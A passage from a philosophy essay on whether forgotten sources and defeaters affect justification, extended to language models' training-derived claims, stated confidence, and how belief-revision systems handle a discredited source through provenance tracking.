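BonJour and Kelly raise a related worry, that forgetting very strong evidence ought to weaken a belief at least somewhat. Goldman responds with a version of preservationism on which memory preserves some justification but not necessarily all of it. This answers BonJour and Kelly, but it doesn't help with Black, because Frise's argument requires only that memory preserves some justification.

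### Forgetting a reason to doubt

People forget reasons against their beliefs as well as reasons for them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you saw boxes in your basement this morning, and then your spouse told you that the children had taken them all outside to build a fort. You should have stopped believing the boxes were in the basement, but you didn't. Now you vividly remember seeing them but have forgotten what your spouse said. The question is whether forgetting alone has made your belief justified again.

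Feldman and McGrath argue that a belief held from memory can be justified, by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose you have a clear memory that there are boxes in the basement and, as far as you can tell, no reason to doubt it. You can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment, and the last two look unreasonable. The argument doesn't cover a person who remembers *that* she had a reason for doubt but not what it was, since that memory is itself a reason for doubt.

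Goldman, Annis, Senor and others think that forgetting can't make a belief more justified, a view Alexander Jackson sums up as "garbage in, garbage out". Senor also argues that if people don't lose justification by forgetting their evidence, they shouldn't gain any by forgetting their doubts. Lackey replies that there is no reason to expect the two kinds of forgetting to have matching effects. Sinan Dogramaci defends the forgetful believer on practical grounds. He argues that people call beliefs unjustified to encourage trustworthy testimony, and that this criticism normally can't have that effect on someone who no longer knows why she formed the belief.

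It may matter whether the doubt was misleading. If your spouse was joking and the boxes never moved, forgetting the joke leaves you with the good evidence you had all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Senor's view that memory adds no support in such a case and only preserves the support that the doubt had blocked until you forgot it. An anti-generativist can accept this, because the belief gains overall justification but no new prima facie justification.

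The sleeper effect is a harder test, because the doubt that fades can be sound. By Feldman and McGrath's reasoning, an opinion that a reader took from an article becomes reasonable once she forgets that the article's author is a fraud. They can reply that she has to work with the reasons she has now, which defends her decision to keep the opinion but doesn't show that the opinion is well founded.

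Preservationists have usually counted it as an advantage that, on their view, forgetting doesn't turn unjustified beliefs into justified ones. Frise argues that they lose this advantage if they let Brown keep her justification because she has forgotten the discredited textbook. He doubts that there is anything wrong with letting ignorance help a person in this way, but if there isn't, preservationism has one fewer advantage over its rivals.

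The table shows whether each theory implies that the belief is justified overall. In the last column, the person had a good reason to believe something and a better reason to doubt it, believed it anyway, and then forgot the reason for doubt. In every case, the person has learned nothing else relevant since.

| Theory | Good source forgotten | Bad source forgotten | Doubt forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
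| Preservationism alone | Justified | No verdict | No verdict |
| Anti-generativism alone | No verdict | No justification from memory | Not justified, according to most defenders |
| Process reliabilism (Goldman) | Justified, if memory is reliable | Not justified | Not justified |
| Seeming to remember as evidence (Feldman and Conee) | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Epistemic conservatism (Harman, McGrath) | Justified in keeping it | Justified in keeping it | Justified in keeping it |
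| Memory as a source of justification (Lackey) | Justified, if she knows she is usually careful | Justified, on the same condition | Justified, on the same condition |
| Access internalism | Justified, if she can tell the belief from a guess | Justified, on the same condition | Justified, on the same condition |
| Retention through dispositions (Sakuragi) | Justified | Not justified, if she lacks the dispositions that good evidence leaves | Depends on the dispositions she still has |

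## Whether preserved justification carries over to a language model

According to preservationism, as Frise states it, a remembered belief is justified overall if it was justified when the person formed it, memory has kept that same belief, and the person has no undefeated reason to doubt it. Ruth's neighbour meets all three conditions, but a language model that answers "31 kilograms" might fail any of them.

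Some philosophers would rule out preserved justification before testing its conditions. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that models lack belief, justification and any way of evaluating truth, so they cannot have knowledge in the traditional sense of justified true belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also denies that models have beliefs, but proposes judging their outputs as claims to knowledge anyway. For example, if a model without access to tracking data tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, the assertion is unjustified regardless of what is happening inside the model. To test the conditions, it is enough to define a belief as a claim that a model consistently asserts and reasons from.

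### Whether training forms justified beliefs

Ruth chose her magazine, and she could have put it back on the rack if it had looked unreliable. Training includes no such choice, since the procedure lowers the penalty on a fabricated article in the same way as on a national survey. The two texts also rarely appear together, because models often don't process several documents at once during training, let alone several on one subject, according to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models.

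Agreement among documents might make up for this. Suppose each source that reports a bread figure is right 60% of the time, wrong reports are spread evenly over ten other figures, and all eleven figures start out equally likely. If three sources that did their own research all report 31 kilograms, the probability that 31 is right is 0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 10 × 0.04³), or about 99.7%. If two of them copied the third, it is 60%, the same as for a single source. Training doesn't directly distinguish these cases, so three differently worded articles raise the probability the model gives to "31" whether or not their writers copied one another.

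Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what training does with conflicting answers. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly, and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share stayed between 44% and 49% for models of four sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

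Scattered errors also help by dividing the probability of error among many wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among ten wrong ones, it is as likely to be wrong as right, but its single most likely answer is correct. The model with 86 million weights answered 53% of new problems correctly after training on random errors and 36% after training on the false rule.

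The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of true and altered text. The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of cases. They were small, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In a differently designed experiment, one false rule did lose ground to the truth, for unclear reasons. Even so, the results suggest that agreement can replace a judgement about sources only where errors are independent, and hundreds of blog posts that repeat a fabricated 31 all make the same error.

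A model might instead learn to recognise reliable documents. In the source-tag experiments, a model absorbed slightly more from definitions whose tag had proved reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect in models with about a billion weights, and it grew with size, so it may be stronger in the much larger commercial models. But a tag counted as reliable in those experiments because its definitions agreed with other training text. If that text had been wrong, training would presumably have favoured the tag whose definitions matched its errors. Outside these experiments, a model can pick up on style. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting texts favoured the more formal ones, but articles with invented statistics can easily be formal too.

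Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output *answerable* to the facts if a discrepancy between the two can affect whether the output is produced, accepted or withdrawn. People who write about household waste, for example, weigh rubbish, criticise one another's surveys and publish corrections. If the effects of that work survive the selection of text and the training, the model's answers inherit what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Discoveries made after training ends cannot reach the model through its weights, although they may reach it through search or another tool.

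Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and checks that would expose an error. It is weakly answerable if a text-only system produces it because numbers like that are typical of laboratory reports, even though the sentence means the same thing in both cases.

A reliabilist can argue that this inheritance is enough. Children learn thousands of facts from adults without assessing whether those adults are reliable, and few people would call all those beliefs unjustified. If training on a much-corrected literature usually produces true claims, those claims have a reliable origin, even if nothing in the process resembles a judgement.

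The reply is that "training on the web" is too broad a description of the process. Training may be very reliable for capital cities, which thousands of people have had reason to check, and unreliable for a household statistic that one magazine made up. The children's case doesn't remove this problem, because a child who learns her facts from a liar has it too. On this account, a model's belief about Canberra probably meets the formation condition, and its belief about bread does not.

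### Whether the weights keep the same belief

Models retain beliefs better than people do in one respect. A released model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so the figure doesn't fade between March and October. The difficulty arises before release, because after the model learns the figure, further training alters the same weights.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Olmo 3's weights saved during pretraining. Scores were stable on ten common sets of questions, including tests of general knowledge, but fluctuated on tests designed to separate shallow habits from deeper ones. In one of these tests, the researchers showed the model some obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, and then asked it about claims that sound wrong but are right, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.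 Success on this test came and went as training continued. The researchers conclude that pretraining doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true.

Another of their tests comes closer to the definition of belief. The researchers gave the 32-billion-weight Olmo model about a hundred unremarkable facts about an unnamed person, such as an alias and the name of his dog, and asked who he was. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards, the model named Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required reasoning from that identification, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next.

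Wen and colleagues found that a single further training step hardly changed the results, which rules out the simplest explanation, that each step jolts the weights. They think that shallow and deeper ways of answering compete for limited room in the weights, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. If so, whether a model holds a belief can depend partly on when its developer stops training.

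Even with fixed weights, a model computes its answer afresh each time, and the answer can vary. If it answers "31" with probability 0.9, five users who ask the same question will all get 31 only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It may therefore seem wrong to say that the model retains a belief at all.

Human memory raises the same problem, since people also tend to reconstruct what they recall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frise argued in 2018 that if believing something means standing in a special relation to a stored representation of it, people have no stored beliefs, because human memory doesn't work in the way that storing them would require. Anyone who argues that models retain no beliefs, on the grounds that they rebuild their answers, therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth.

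*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) suggests that models may have *tacit knowledge* in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, roughly an internal structure that explains a range of behaviour without being an explicit statement. If one such structure leads a model to answer "31 kilograms", to reword the claim correctly and to calculate 310 tonnes for a town, it is fair to say that the model has kept one belief, even if the wording varies. Researchers would have to find the structure to show this, because separate mechanisms could also produce similar answers.

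Later documents may also have replaced the original source as the support for a claim. In the human version, called the *information effect*, a witness hears an accurate account of an event afterwards and works it into her own recollection. Some philosophers think she is merely lucky to be right, while Kourken Michaelian argues that she can still have knowledge. A model is in a similar position if it first encountered the capital of Australia on one web page and then on a hundred thousand others. Its belief may be well supported, but it would be odd to say that memory preserved the support it got from the first page.

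### Reasons for doubt that cover a whole class of claims

Frise describes a kind of doubt that doesn't require remembering the source. A *higher-order defeater* indicates that all the evidence a person has ever had for a claim, taken together, doesn't support it well enough. Frise thinks people seldom acquire one, because someone who has forgotten her evidence can usually suppose that she had more than the part now in question.

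Such doubts are much easier to come by with models. The five models from 2026 in the biomedical reference study gave a completely correct reference only about a third of the time. That result reflects everything training contributed to the answers, so nobody needs to know which documents were involved to see that an unchecked reference from one of those models deserves little trust. If the model asserts and reasons from the claim that models often invent references, it also has a defeater, under the same thin definition by which it has beliefs.

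Even if a model's weights contain a reason for doubt, the model may not respond to it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence deviated from the rules of probability. For example, models responded with low confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which by those rules should leave confidence unchanged.

### Confidence as a substitute for a remembered source

Feldman and Conee would point to the evidence Ruth's neighbour has now, such as the feeling of remembering, rather than ask where he got his figure. The closest equivalent in a model would be a signal that accompanies its claims and tends to be stronger for true ones. The obvious candidate is the confidence a model states when asked.

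*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to be sceptical: a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, but the people who wrote "I'm 90% sure" in its training data were not describing the model's accuracy.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Brier score to the confidence that 15 leading models stated in their answers. The score is the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a random guesser that states 25% confidence averages about 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always claims to be certain averages 0.30. Several of the models had reasonable accuracy but still scored worse than a random guesser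 with well-calibrated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Weaker models can be much further off. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered 16% to 29% of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The probabilities they assigned to the text of their answers were 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion weights that report nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If reported confidence is the counterpart of seeming to remember, then in these models it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

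*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's activations contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is correct, which a simple probe can read. The model's stated confidence is encoded in a different direction, almost at a right angle to the direction that encodes this estimate (the cosine between them was below 0.04). Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error to between a seventh and a quarter of its earlier size.

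People's confidence seems to follow how easily they recall something, and Frise cites research that ease of recall is generally a reliable guide to accuracy. A model has something like ease of recall in its activations and answer probabilities, but what it tells the user reflects this only loosely. An internalist who cares about evidence available to the believer would have to decide whether a signal counts as available if it takes a researcher with a probe to report it.

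Asking the model to describe its own state doesn't settle the matter. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applied two conditions from the philosophy of testimony to models' reports about themselves. The report must refer to the state in question, and the state must cause the report. She compared about 90,000 continuations from two families of open models at 66 points in pretraining and, for one family, at three later stages. Reports from models fresh from pretraining failed the first condition. After further training, the reports still varied with the wording of the question and showed no dependence on any inner state. She studied what models tell users about their own "minds", so the result bears only indirectly on a statement like "I'm fairly sure it's 31 kilograms". It is still a reason not to treat "I remember reading this" as evidence that anything like remembering took place.

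Even if developers solved all this and a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy perfectly, the model would still state falsehoods. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must give some probability to false facts.

Good calibration would also not replace provenance, because a user can judge from a model's confidence how much to trust a claim now, on average, but not which claims to reconsider when news about a source arrives. Suppose a well-calibrated model states 100 claims with 80% confidence, and 80 are true. Ten of the 100 came from Ruth's magazine, and all ten are false. When the scandal breaks, someone who knows which claims came from the magazine can discard those ten, and 89% of the remaining 90 will be true. Someone who has only the confidence figure has to keep or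 drop all 100.

### Keeping a claim because the model already holds it

Epistemic conservatism looks like the easiest theory to extend to models, because it requires only an existing belief, without a source, a reliable origin or a feeling of remembering. If it does extend, a model has some justification for the 31-kilogram figure, and for every other falsehood it asserts consistently and has no reason to doubt.

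Epistemic conservatives hold that a person can be justified in keeping a belief after forgetting its source. McGrath defends this view on the grounds that dropping a belief for no reason seems unreasonable, but that defence applies poorly to language models. A person who drops a belief has changed her mind and can be asked why, whereas a model with fixed weights never faces that choice. When further training changes the model's answers, the decision was the developer's. The fact that an old model believed a claim is a weak reason for a developer to keep it in a new version, since the developer can usually still check the training corpus.

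Developers often make exact copies of models, and each new copy is a little like Smith's duplicate, who comes into existence with no past. The duplicate is a problem for conservatism as well as for preservationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that conservatism can't explain why his beliefs are justified at the moment he appears, though it can a moment later. But preservationism handles copied models better than conservatism does, because a copy of the weights has a causal history that runs back through the original to its training. If that history gave the original any justification, copying could plausibly pass it on, as memory does.

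The theory also leaves out the user, who needs her own reason to accept what the model tells her. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reports a view on which people may be able to gain knowledge from a sentence if an earlier information state reliably caused it, even if the speaker believes nothing. Reliability then plays the role that belief plays in conservatism. A related idea in the philosophy of memory is that remembering is like reading your own diary, so you are justified only if you have reason to trust the person who wrote it. A model's weights would then be like a diary written by millions of anonymous strangers. David Barnett objects that the diary view of human memory treats two beliefs alike once the reasons for both are forgotten, even if one was better justified at first. For a user who has only the model's answers, treating them alike seems right.

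### The case for and the case against

The case for calling a model's sourceless claims justified is best made with a fact like the capital of Australia. People have been checking and correcting statements of that fact for over a century, and the errors that remain in the corpus presumably don't all favor the same wrong answer. Training on this text produces an answer that is nearly always right, and the fixed weights preserve it. Most people can't say where they learned that the capital is Canberra either. If having forgotten the source doesn't make them unjustified, it is hard to see why never having recorded one should make the model unjustified, at least for a reliabilist. The argument doesn't depend on the model remembering, feeling or judging anything, and it covers a very large number of ordinary facts.

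The bread figure is a reason to doubt that preserved justification carries over. A model learns it by the same procedure, from equally consistent text, and can state it just as readily. Preservationism holds that a belief keeps whatever justification it had at the start, but this one had none, unlike Ruth's, which began with a reasonable decision to trust a magazine. There is also little sign that the model's confidence would expose the figure, since an error that everyone repeats looks the same in the corpus as a fact. A defender can answer that the figure is simply unjustified, as Goldman considers the tabloid reader's belief about broccoli to be. That seems right, but it means that "justified" applies to a model's claims one class at a time, and we would have to look for an isolated statistic's source to find out which class it belongs to.

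## What a discredited source calls for when nobody knows which claims it taught

When the scandal broke, Ruth couldn't tell that one of her beliefs came from the magazine. A developer can be in the same position on a much larger scale. Suppose a publisher admits that it invented statistics for years. Its articles were in the training corpus, and nobody can list the claims the model learned from them. What Ruth or the developer should do depends partly on whether news about a source gives any reason to doubt a belief that the believer can't trace to it.

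### Whether the news counts against the belief

In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath (2007) gives an example of a belief whose source you have forgotten. When you were a child, a family friend, Mr. X, told you that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War. You no longer remember who told you, and you have no reason to think it was Mr. X. McGrath holds that learning Mr. X is unreliable doesn't make it rational for you to give up the belief.

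He argues that people can revise their beliefs only with what they have to work with now. Suppose your six-year-old son told you, falsely, that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War, and you believed him although you had good reason not to. Years later you still believe it but have forgotten where you got it. It now looks to you like everything else you know about history, so dropping it makes as little sense as dropping the rest. If you happened to drop it but still believed that there were three Punic Wars, you couldn't defend treating the two differently.

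This seems to conflict with McGrath's later view that undercutting targets a belief's actual basis, whatever the person thinks that basis is. Ruth's figure did come from the magazine. But in the 2007 paper he doubts that long-forgotten evidence is still the basis of a belief, because it no longer helps sustain the belief. If he is right, the scandal undermines evidence that Ruth's belief was no longer based on.

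McGrath allows, however, that a person can have a defeater without noticing it, if she could construct one from what is already in her mind. Someone who reaches a belief by the gambler's fallacy and remembers the reasoning could see that it was bad. The logician Gottlob Frege, by contrast, was rational to accept an axiom that contradicted his other beliefs, because it took Bertrand Russell's brilliance to find the contradiction. McGrath draws the line at what ordinary human abilities can manage, which he admits is vague. Ruth can't construct a defeater, since her figure might have come from an article, the radio or her brother-in-law. If she remembered that she had only ever read about household waste in that one magazine, she could infer that the figure came from there, and she would have a defeater.

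A second view is that the news should cast a little doubt on everything. Feldman (1989), in a review of Gilbert Harman's book *Change in View*, describes a kind of support that would explain why. He couldn't say how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him on this one recently. He argues that this track record justifies the belief now. Feldman doesn't discuss discredited sources in the review, but his argument can be extended to them. If a good track record supports Ruth's figure, and she learns that one of her regular sources made things up, then her record is worse than she thought. Every belief that depends on the record loses some support, including the ones that came from careful surveys.

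A person who learns that a magazine she used to read was unreliable needn't doubt all her beliefs equally. If the magazine covered household matters, it gives her no reason to doubt what she knows about the names of governors. But she does need some idea of how much she learned from it, and she may have little if she has forgotten her sources.

Process reliabilists can say that the news doesn't remove any justification, because Ruth's belief, like the tabloid reader's belief about broccoli, never had any. This verdict applies to each claim separately and is exactly right about which ones are bad. But Ruth can't use it as advice, because she can't tell which of her own beliefs are unjustified, like her figure, and which are justified, like her neighbour's.

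Part of this disagreement, as in the broccoli cases, is about whether to ask if a belief was formed well or if it should be kept now. Burge allows for both questions in his account of testimony. He separates a hearer's own support from an "extended body of warrant", which includes the support of everyone further back in the chain. McGrath suggests treating memory the same way, and he accepts that *knowledge* depends on the whole chain. On that view, Ruth may keep believing her figure even though she never knew it.

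The dispute over whether a discredited source calls for a little doubt or none is partly about how to describe belief. Harman treats belief as mostly all-or-nothing, so a small loss of confidence has no effect. For someone who thinks in probabilities, the same loss can matter a great deal if she asserts only claims that meet a set level of confidence.

### Keeping the reasons for a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists have theories of how beliefs should change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the field took shape in the mid-1980s and came partly from programmers' methods for updating databases. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of change. In an *expansion*, a person learns something new. In a *revision*, she learns something that contradicts what she believed, so she must give up some old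 beliefs. In a *contraction*, she gives up a belief because she finds that her reasons for it are invalid, for example after discovering that a measuring instrument was faulty.

A study that weighed household rubbish and found 12 kilograms would call for a revision, because 12 and 31 can't both be right. The scandal calls for a contraction, which is harder to notice because "the magazine invented its figures" is consistent with "households throw away 31 kilograms". Someone who only checks her beliefs for contradictions will never find this problem.

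One way to find the beliefs that depended on a discredited source is to store the reasons for every belief. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for each belief in a larger reasoning program. His *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified account of it. Each statement is either *in* (currently believed) or *out*. Each reason has the form (*I*, *O*, *c*), which means that if every statement in the list *I* is in and every statement in the list *O* is out, then *c* must be in. A statement can be in only if a noncircular chain of reasons supports it.

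Suppose the system starts with two premises, that the magazine printed 31 kilograms (A) and that a town has 10,000 households (H). It also has three reasons:

1. ({}, {D}, M): unless somebody has discredited the magazine (D), it is reliable (M).
2. ({M, A}, {}, B): if the magazine is reliable and printed 31 kilograms, households throw away 31 kilograms (B).
3. ({B, H}, {}, T): if households throw away 31 kilograms and the town has 10,000 of them, the town throws away 310 tonnes (T).

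Before the scandal, D is out, so M, B and T are all in. When the news arrives, the user adds D as a premise, and the program takes M out because D is in, B out because M is out, and T out because B is out. The program still holds that the magazine printed the figure and that the town has 10,000 households. "Out" means only that the program no longer holds a claim, so it doesn't conclude that 31 is wrong, which is the right response to an undercutter.

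The user never had to ask which claims came from the magazine. If the system also had a justification for B based on the national survey, it would keep B and T, because a belief survives as long as one independent justification remains.

Doyle gives an upper limit on the computing time this takes when no reason depends on something being *out*. The time grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs, so doubling the beliefs could mean eight times the work. Reasons like the first one, which hold "unless" something is true, can make the time grow exponentially in the worst case.

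### Keeping only the beliefs

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman argued that people don't keep track of their reasons and shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds. According to Feldman, Harman held that people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe their reasons for it are no good. Ruth believes the magazine was no good, but she doesn't believe it was her reason, so under this rule she can keep believing the figure.

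On this *coherence* approach, someone who learns something new keeps as many beliefs as possible while making them fit together. Gärdenfors developed a formal version with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson. It represents a state of belief as a set of sentences ranked by *epistemic entrenchment*, and a person who has to give up either *p* or *q* gives up the less entrenched one. Doyle quotes a 1990 paper in which Gärdenfors argued against keeping records of reasons: "It is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors added that people don't often have to withdraw a justification, so the benefit is small.

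Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never calculated how much work either method takes. If the entrenchment ranking captures everything the reasons do, then keeping it up to date must take roughly as much work as keeping the reasons. He also points out that a program's designer needn't copy human habits, since people may well prefer a system that reasons better than they do.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, identifies the form of reasoning at issue, which is that one method of changing beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. But a method that is too hard for one believer may be easy for another. A person can't remember the source of every fact she knows, whereas a database can easily store a document number beside each of a million claims.

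People's poor memory for reasons may also show only that they often don't reason as they should. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends, against Harman, the ordinary judgement that participants in the debriefing studies were irrational to keep their beliefs. Those participants knew what the evidence had been, so the paper's conclusion could be right about them without settling Ruth's case.

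Doyle also shows that a system with reasons can imitate Harman's rule. The programmer gives every belief *p* one further reason, ({}, {"someone has directly challenged *p*"}, *p*), which keeps the belief in until somebody challenges it. In the bread example, this reason keeps B in after the scandal, even though the chain through the magazine has broken, because the news discredits the magazine without directly challenging the figure. Harman's rule would thus protect the figure even in a system that recorded the figure's source, unless the user also counted the loss of the original reason as a challenge.

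In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, John Pollock and Anthony Gillies argue that belief change must take account of the arguments behind beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour have the same beliefs, including the 31-kilogram figure and the news about the magazine, and rank them the same way. A theory that uses only the beliefs and their ranking must give the same result for both, even though only Ruth's figure has lost its support. A coherence theorist can answer that their rankings would differ if the rankings reflected their reasons. But then the ranking has to store the information that the theory was supposed to do without.

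### What a trained model has in place of reasons

A trained model resembles the coherence approach in what it stores. Its weights may produce both "31 kilograms" and "the magazine invented its figures" with nothing to link the two. The model also has a loose counterpart to entrenchment, since a claim repeated in thousands of documents is presumably harder to remove with further training than one that appears in two.

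The resemblance is much weaker when beliefs have to change. Harman and Gärdenfors expect a believer to deal with contradictions, and Harman says people should avoid beliefs they recognise as inconsistent. A released model's weights don't change by themselves, and the training loss has no term that penalises conflicting claims. Training also isn't set up to preserve as many old beliefs as possible, since each step changes weights that many claims share.

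Repetition in a corpus, the counterpart to entrenchment, is also a poor guide to how credible a claim is. Doyle mentions several things that can make one belief more entrenched than another, including its probability and the authority of its source. Repetition includes copies, so after the magazine is discredited, every blog post that repeated its figure still counts in the figure's favor.

A developer can keep the reasons for a model's claims outside the model. When software looks up a document and adds it to the prompt, the document is a recorded reason for the answer, and deleting it from the database removes that support for later answers. For claims stored in the weights, the closest thing to such a record is the training corpus, if the developer has kept it.

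### A thousand claims and one bad source

An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing record matters. Suppose a person or a model holds 1,000 claims with a confidence of 0.95 in each, and 95% of the claims from good sources are true. Source X taught 100 of the 1,000 claims, and it then emerges that X is right only half the time.

With full provenance, the holder lowers X's 100 claims to 0.50 and leaves the other 900 at 0.95. Without it, every claim has a one in ten chance of being X's, so the confidence in each one becomes

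0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

Both holders expect 905 of the 1,000 claims to be true, but without provenance every claim now looks the same.

This matters when the holder has to decide what to assert. If the rule is to assert only claims with a probability above 0.90, the holder without provenance still asserts all 1,000, of which about 95 are false. If the threshold is 0.92, it asserts none and withholds about 905 true claims. The holder with provenance asserts the same 900 claims at either threshold. About 45 of those are false, and about 50 of the 100 it withholds are true.

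If a share *s* of all the claims came from X, confidence without provenance falls to 0.95 − 0.45*s*. The holder therefore keeps everything under the 0.90 rule if *s* is below about 11%, and under the 0.92 rule if *s* is below about 7%. X's share is 10%, which lies between these limits, so the small change in the rule makes a large difference.

Most real sources account for only a tiny share of what someone believes. If the magazine taught Ruth one belief in a thousand, her confidence in each belief should fall from 0.95 to 0.9496, a change too small for her to notice. In practice, then, spreading a little doubt over everything usually has the same result as McGrath's view that there is no defeat, and Ruth repeats her figure either way.

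The small losses add up, however. Suppose twelve sources are discredited one after another, each responsible for 1% of the claims. After the eleventh, confidence in each claim is 0.9005, and a holder who asserts everything above 0.90 still asserts all 1,000 claims. The twelfth lowers confidence to 0.896, and she can no longer assert any of them, including the 880 from good sources.

Even rough information about sources helps a great deal. Suppose a method flags 80% of X's claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 80 of X's claims and 90 good ones, so confidence in a flagged claim is

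(80 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.95) ÷ 170 ≈ 0.74

The other 830 claims include only 20 from X, which puts them at about 0.94. The holder can now keep those 830 under either rule.

| What the holder can tell about X's claims | Asserts above 0.90 | Asserts above 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 1,000, about 95 false | None, so about 905 true claims lost |
| A partial trace | 830, about 50 false, about 125 true claims lost | The same |
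| Exactly which ones they are | 900, about 45 false, about 50 true claims lost | The same |

One way to compare the rows is to give each true assertion 1 point and subtract 10 for each false one. Without provenance, asserting everything scores 905 − 950 = −45, which is worse than the 0 for asserting nothing. Full provenance scores 855 − 450 = 405, and the partial trace scores about 275. The partial trace therefore gets about two thirds of the full-provenance score, even though it is wrong about more than half of the claims it flags.

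That depends on X being a large source. If X had taught only 10 of the 1,000 claims, the same method would flag 8 of them along with 99 good ones, and confidence in a flagged claim would be about 0.92, barely different from confidence in the rest. A single web page in a corpus of billions is a far smaller source, so a method for tracing its claims would need an extremely low false alarm rate.

Weak clues can sometimes help identify which claims came from X. If X wrote only about household matters, and half of the holder's 200 claims on that subject came from X, confidence in those 200 falls to 0.725 while confidence in the other 800 stays at 0.95. Probes can detect traces of training order in some models, and these might help in a similar way if a developer had added all of X's material in one late batch.

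### Claims with more than one source

So far each claim has had a single source. Suppose instead that X and a good source independently report the same claim, which was as likely true as false beforehand. A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Two such sources make the odds 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a probability of about 0.997.

When X turns out to be right half the time, its report multiplies the odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. The good source still gives odds of 19 to 1, so the claim's probability falls only from about 0.997 to 0.95. This is the numerical version of Doyle's rule that a belief is kept while an independent justification for it remains.

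If the other source had copied X, the claim would fall to 0.50, because there was only one original report. A record that lists both sources doesn't distinguish these cases unless it also shows where the second one got the claim.

A record of X's claims alone is therefore not enough. Suppose that 60 of X's 100 claims also come from one good, independent source and 40 don't. Someone with the whole record puts the 60 at 0.95 and the 40 at 0.50. Someone who knows only which claims X taught, and how many of those have other support, must put all 100 at

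0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Under either rule she drops all of them and loses about 57 true claims that she had good reason to keep.

The even prior may also understate X's value. For a yes-or-no claim, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. But a figure like 31 kilograms has many possible alternatives. If eleven figures are equally likely at first, and X's errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones, a report from X raises the probability of the figure it names from 9% to 50%. If a good source has already raised a figure's probability to 95%, X's agreement raises it to about 99.5%. This assumes that X's mistakes are random, but a writer who invents figures may prefer the ones that readers already expect.

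### Claims worked out from other claims

People and models also hold claims that X never stated but that somebody worked out from what X did state. One is the town's total of 310 tonnes, which was calculated from the figure for each household and the number of households. If each input has a 0.95 probability of being right and the two are independent, the probability that both are right is about 0.90. After the scandal, the probability for the input from X falls to 0.50, so the probability that both are right falls to 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.48. The total could still be right by accident, so its probability of being right is at least 0.90 before the scandal and 0.48 after it.

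The more claims a conclusion rests on, the more likely it is that at least one came from X. X supplied a tenth of the thousand claims, so a conclusion that draws on four of them at random has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of using at least one of X's. With ten claims, the chance is 65%.

Such conclusions are also harder to trace. Suppose the town prints its total in a waste plan and a model learns it from there. A perfect record of the model's own sources would list the town, which has a reputation for honesty. To connect the total to the magazine, the record would also have to include the town's calculation. Doyle's system can make that connection because it stores every step as a reason, but someone has to enter the steps, and authors often don't write them down.

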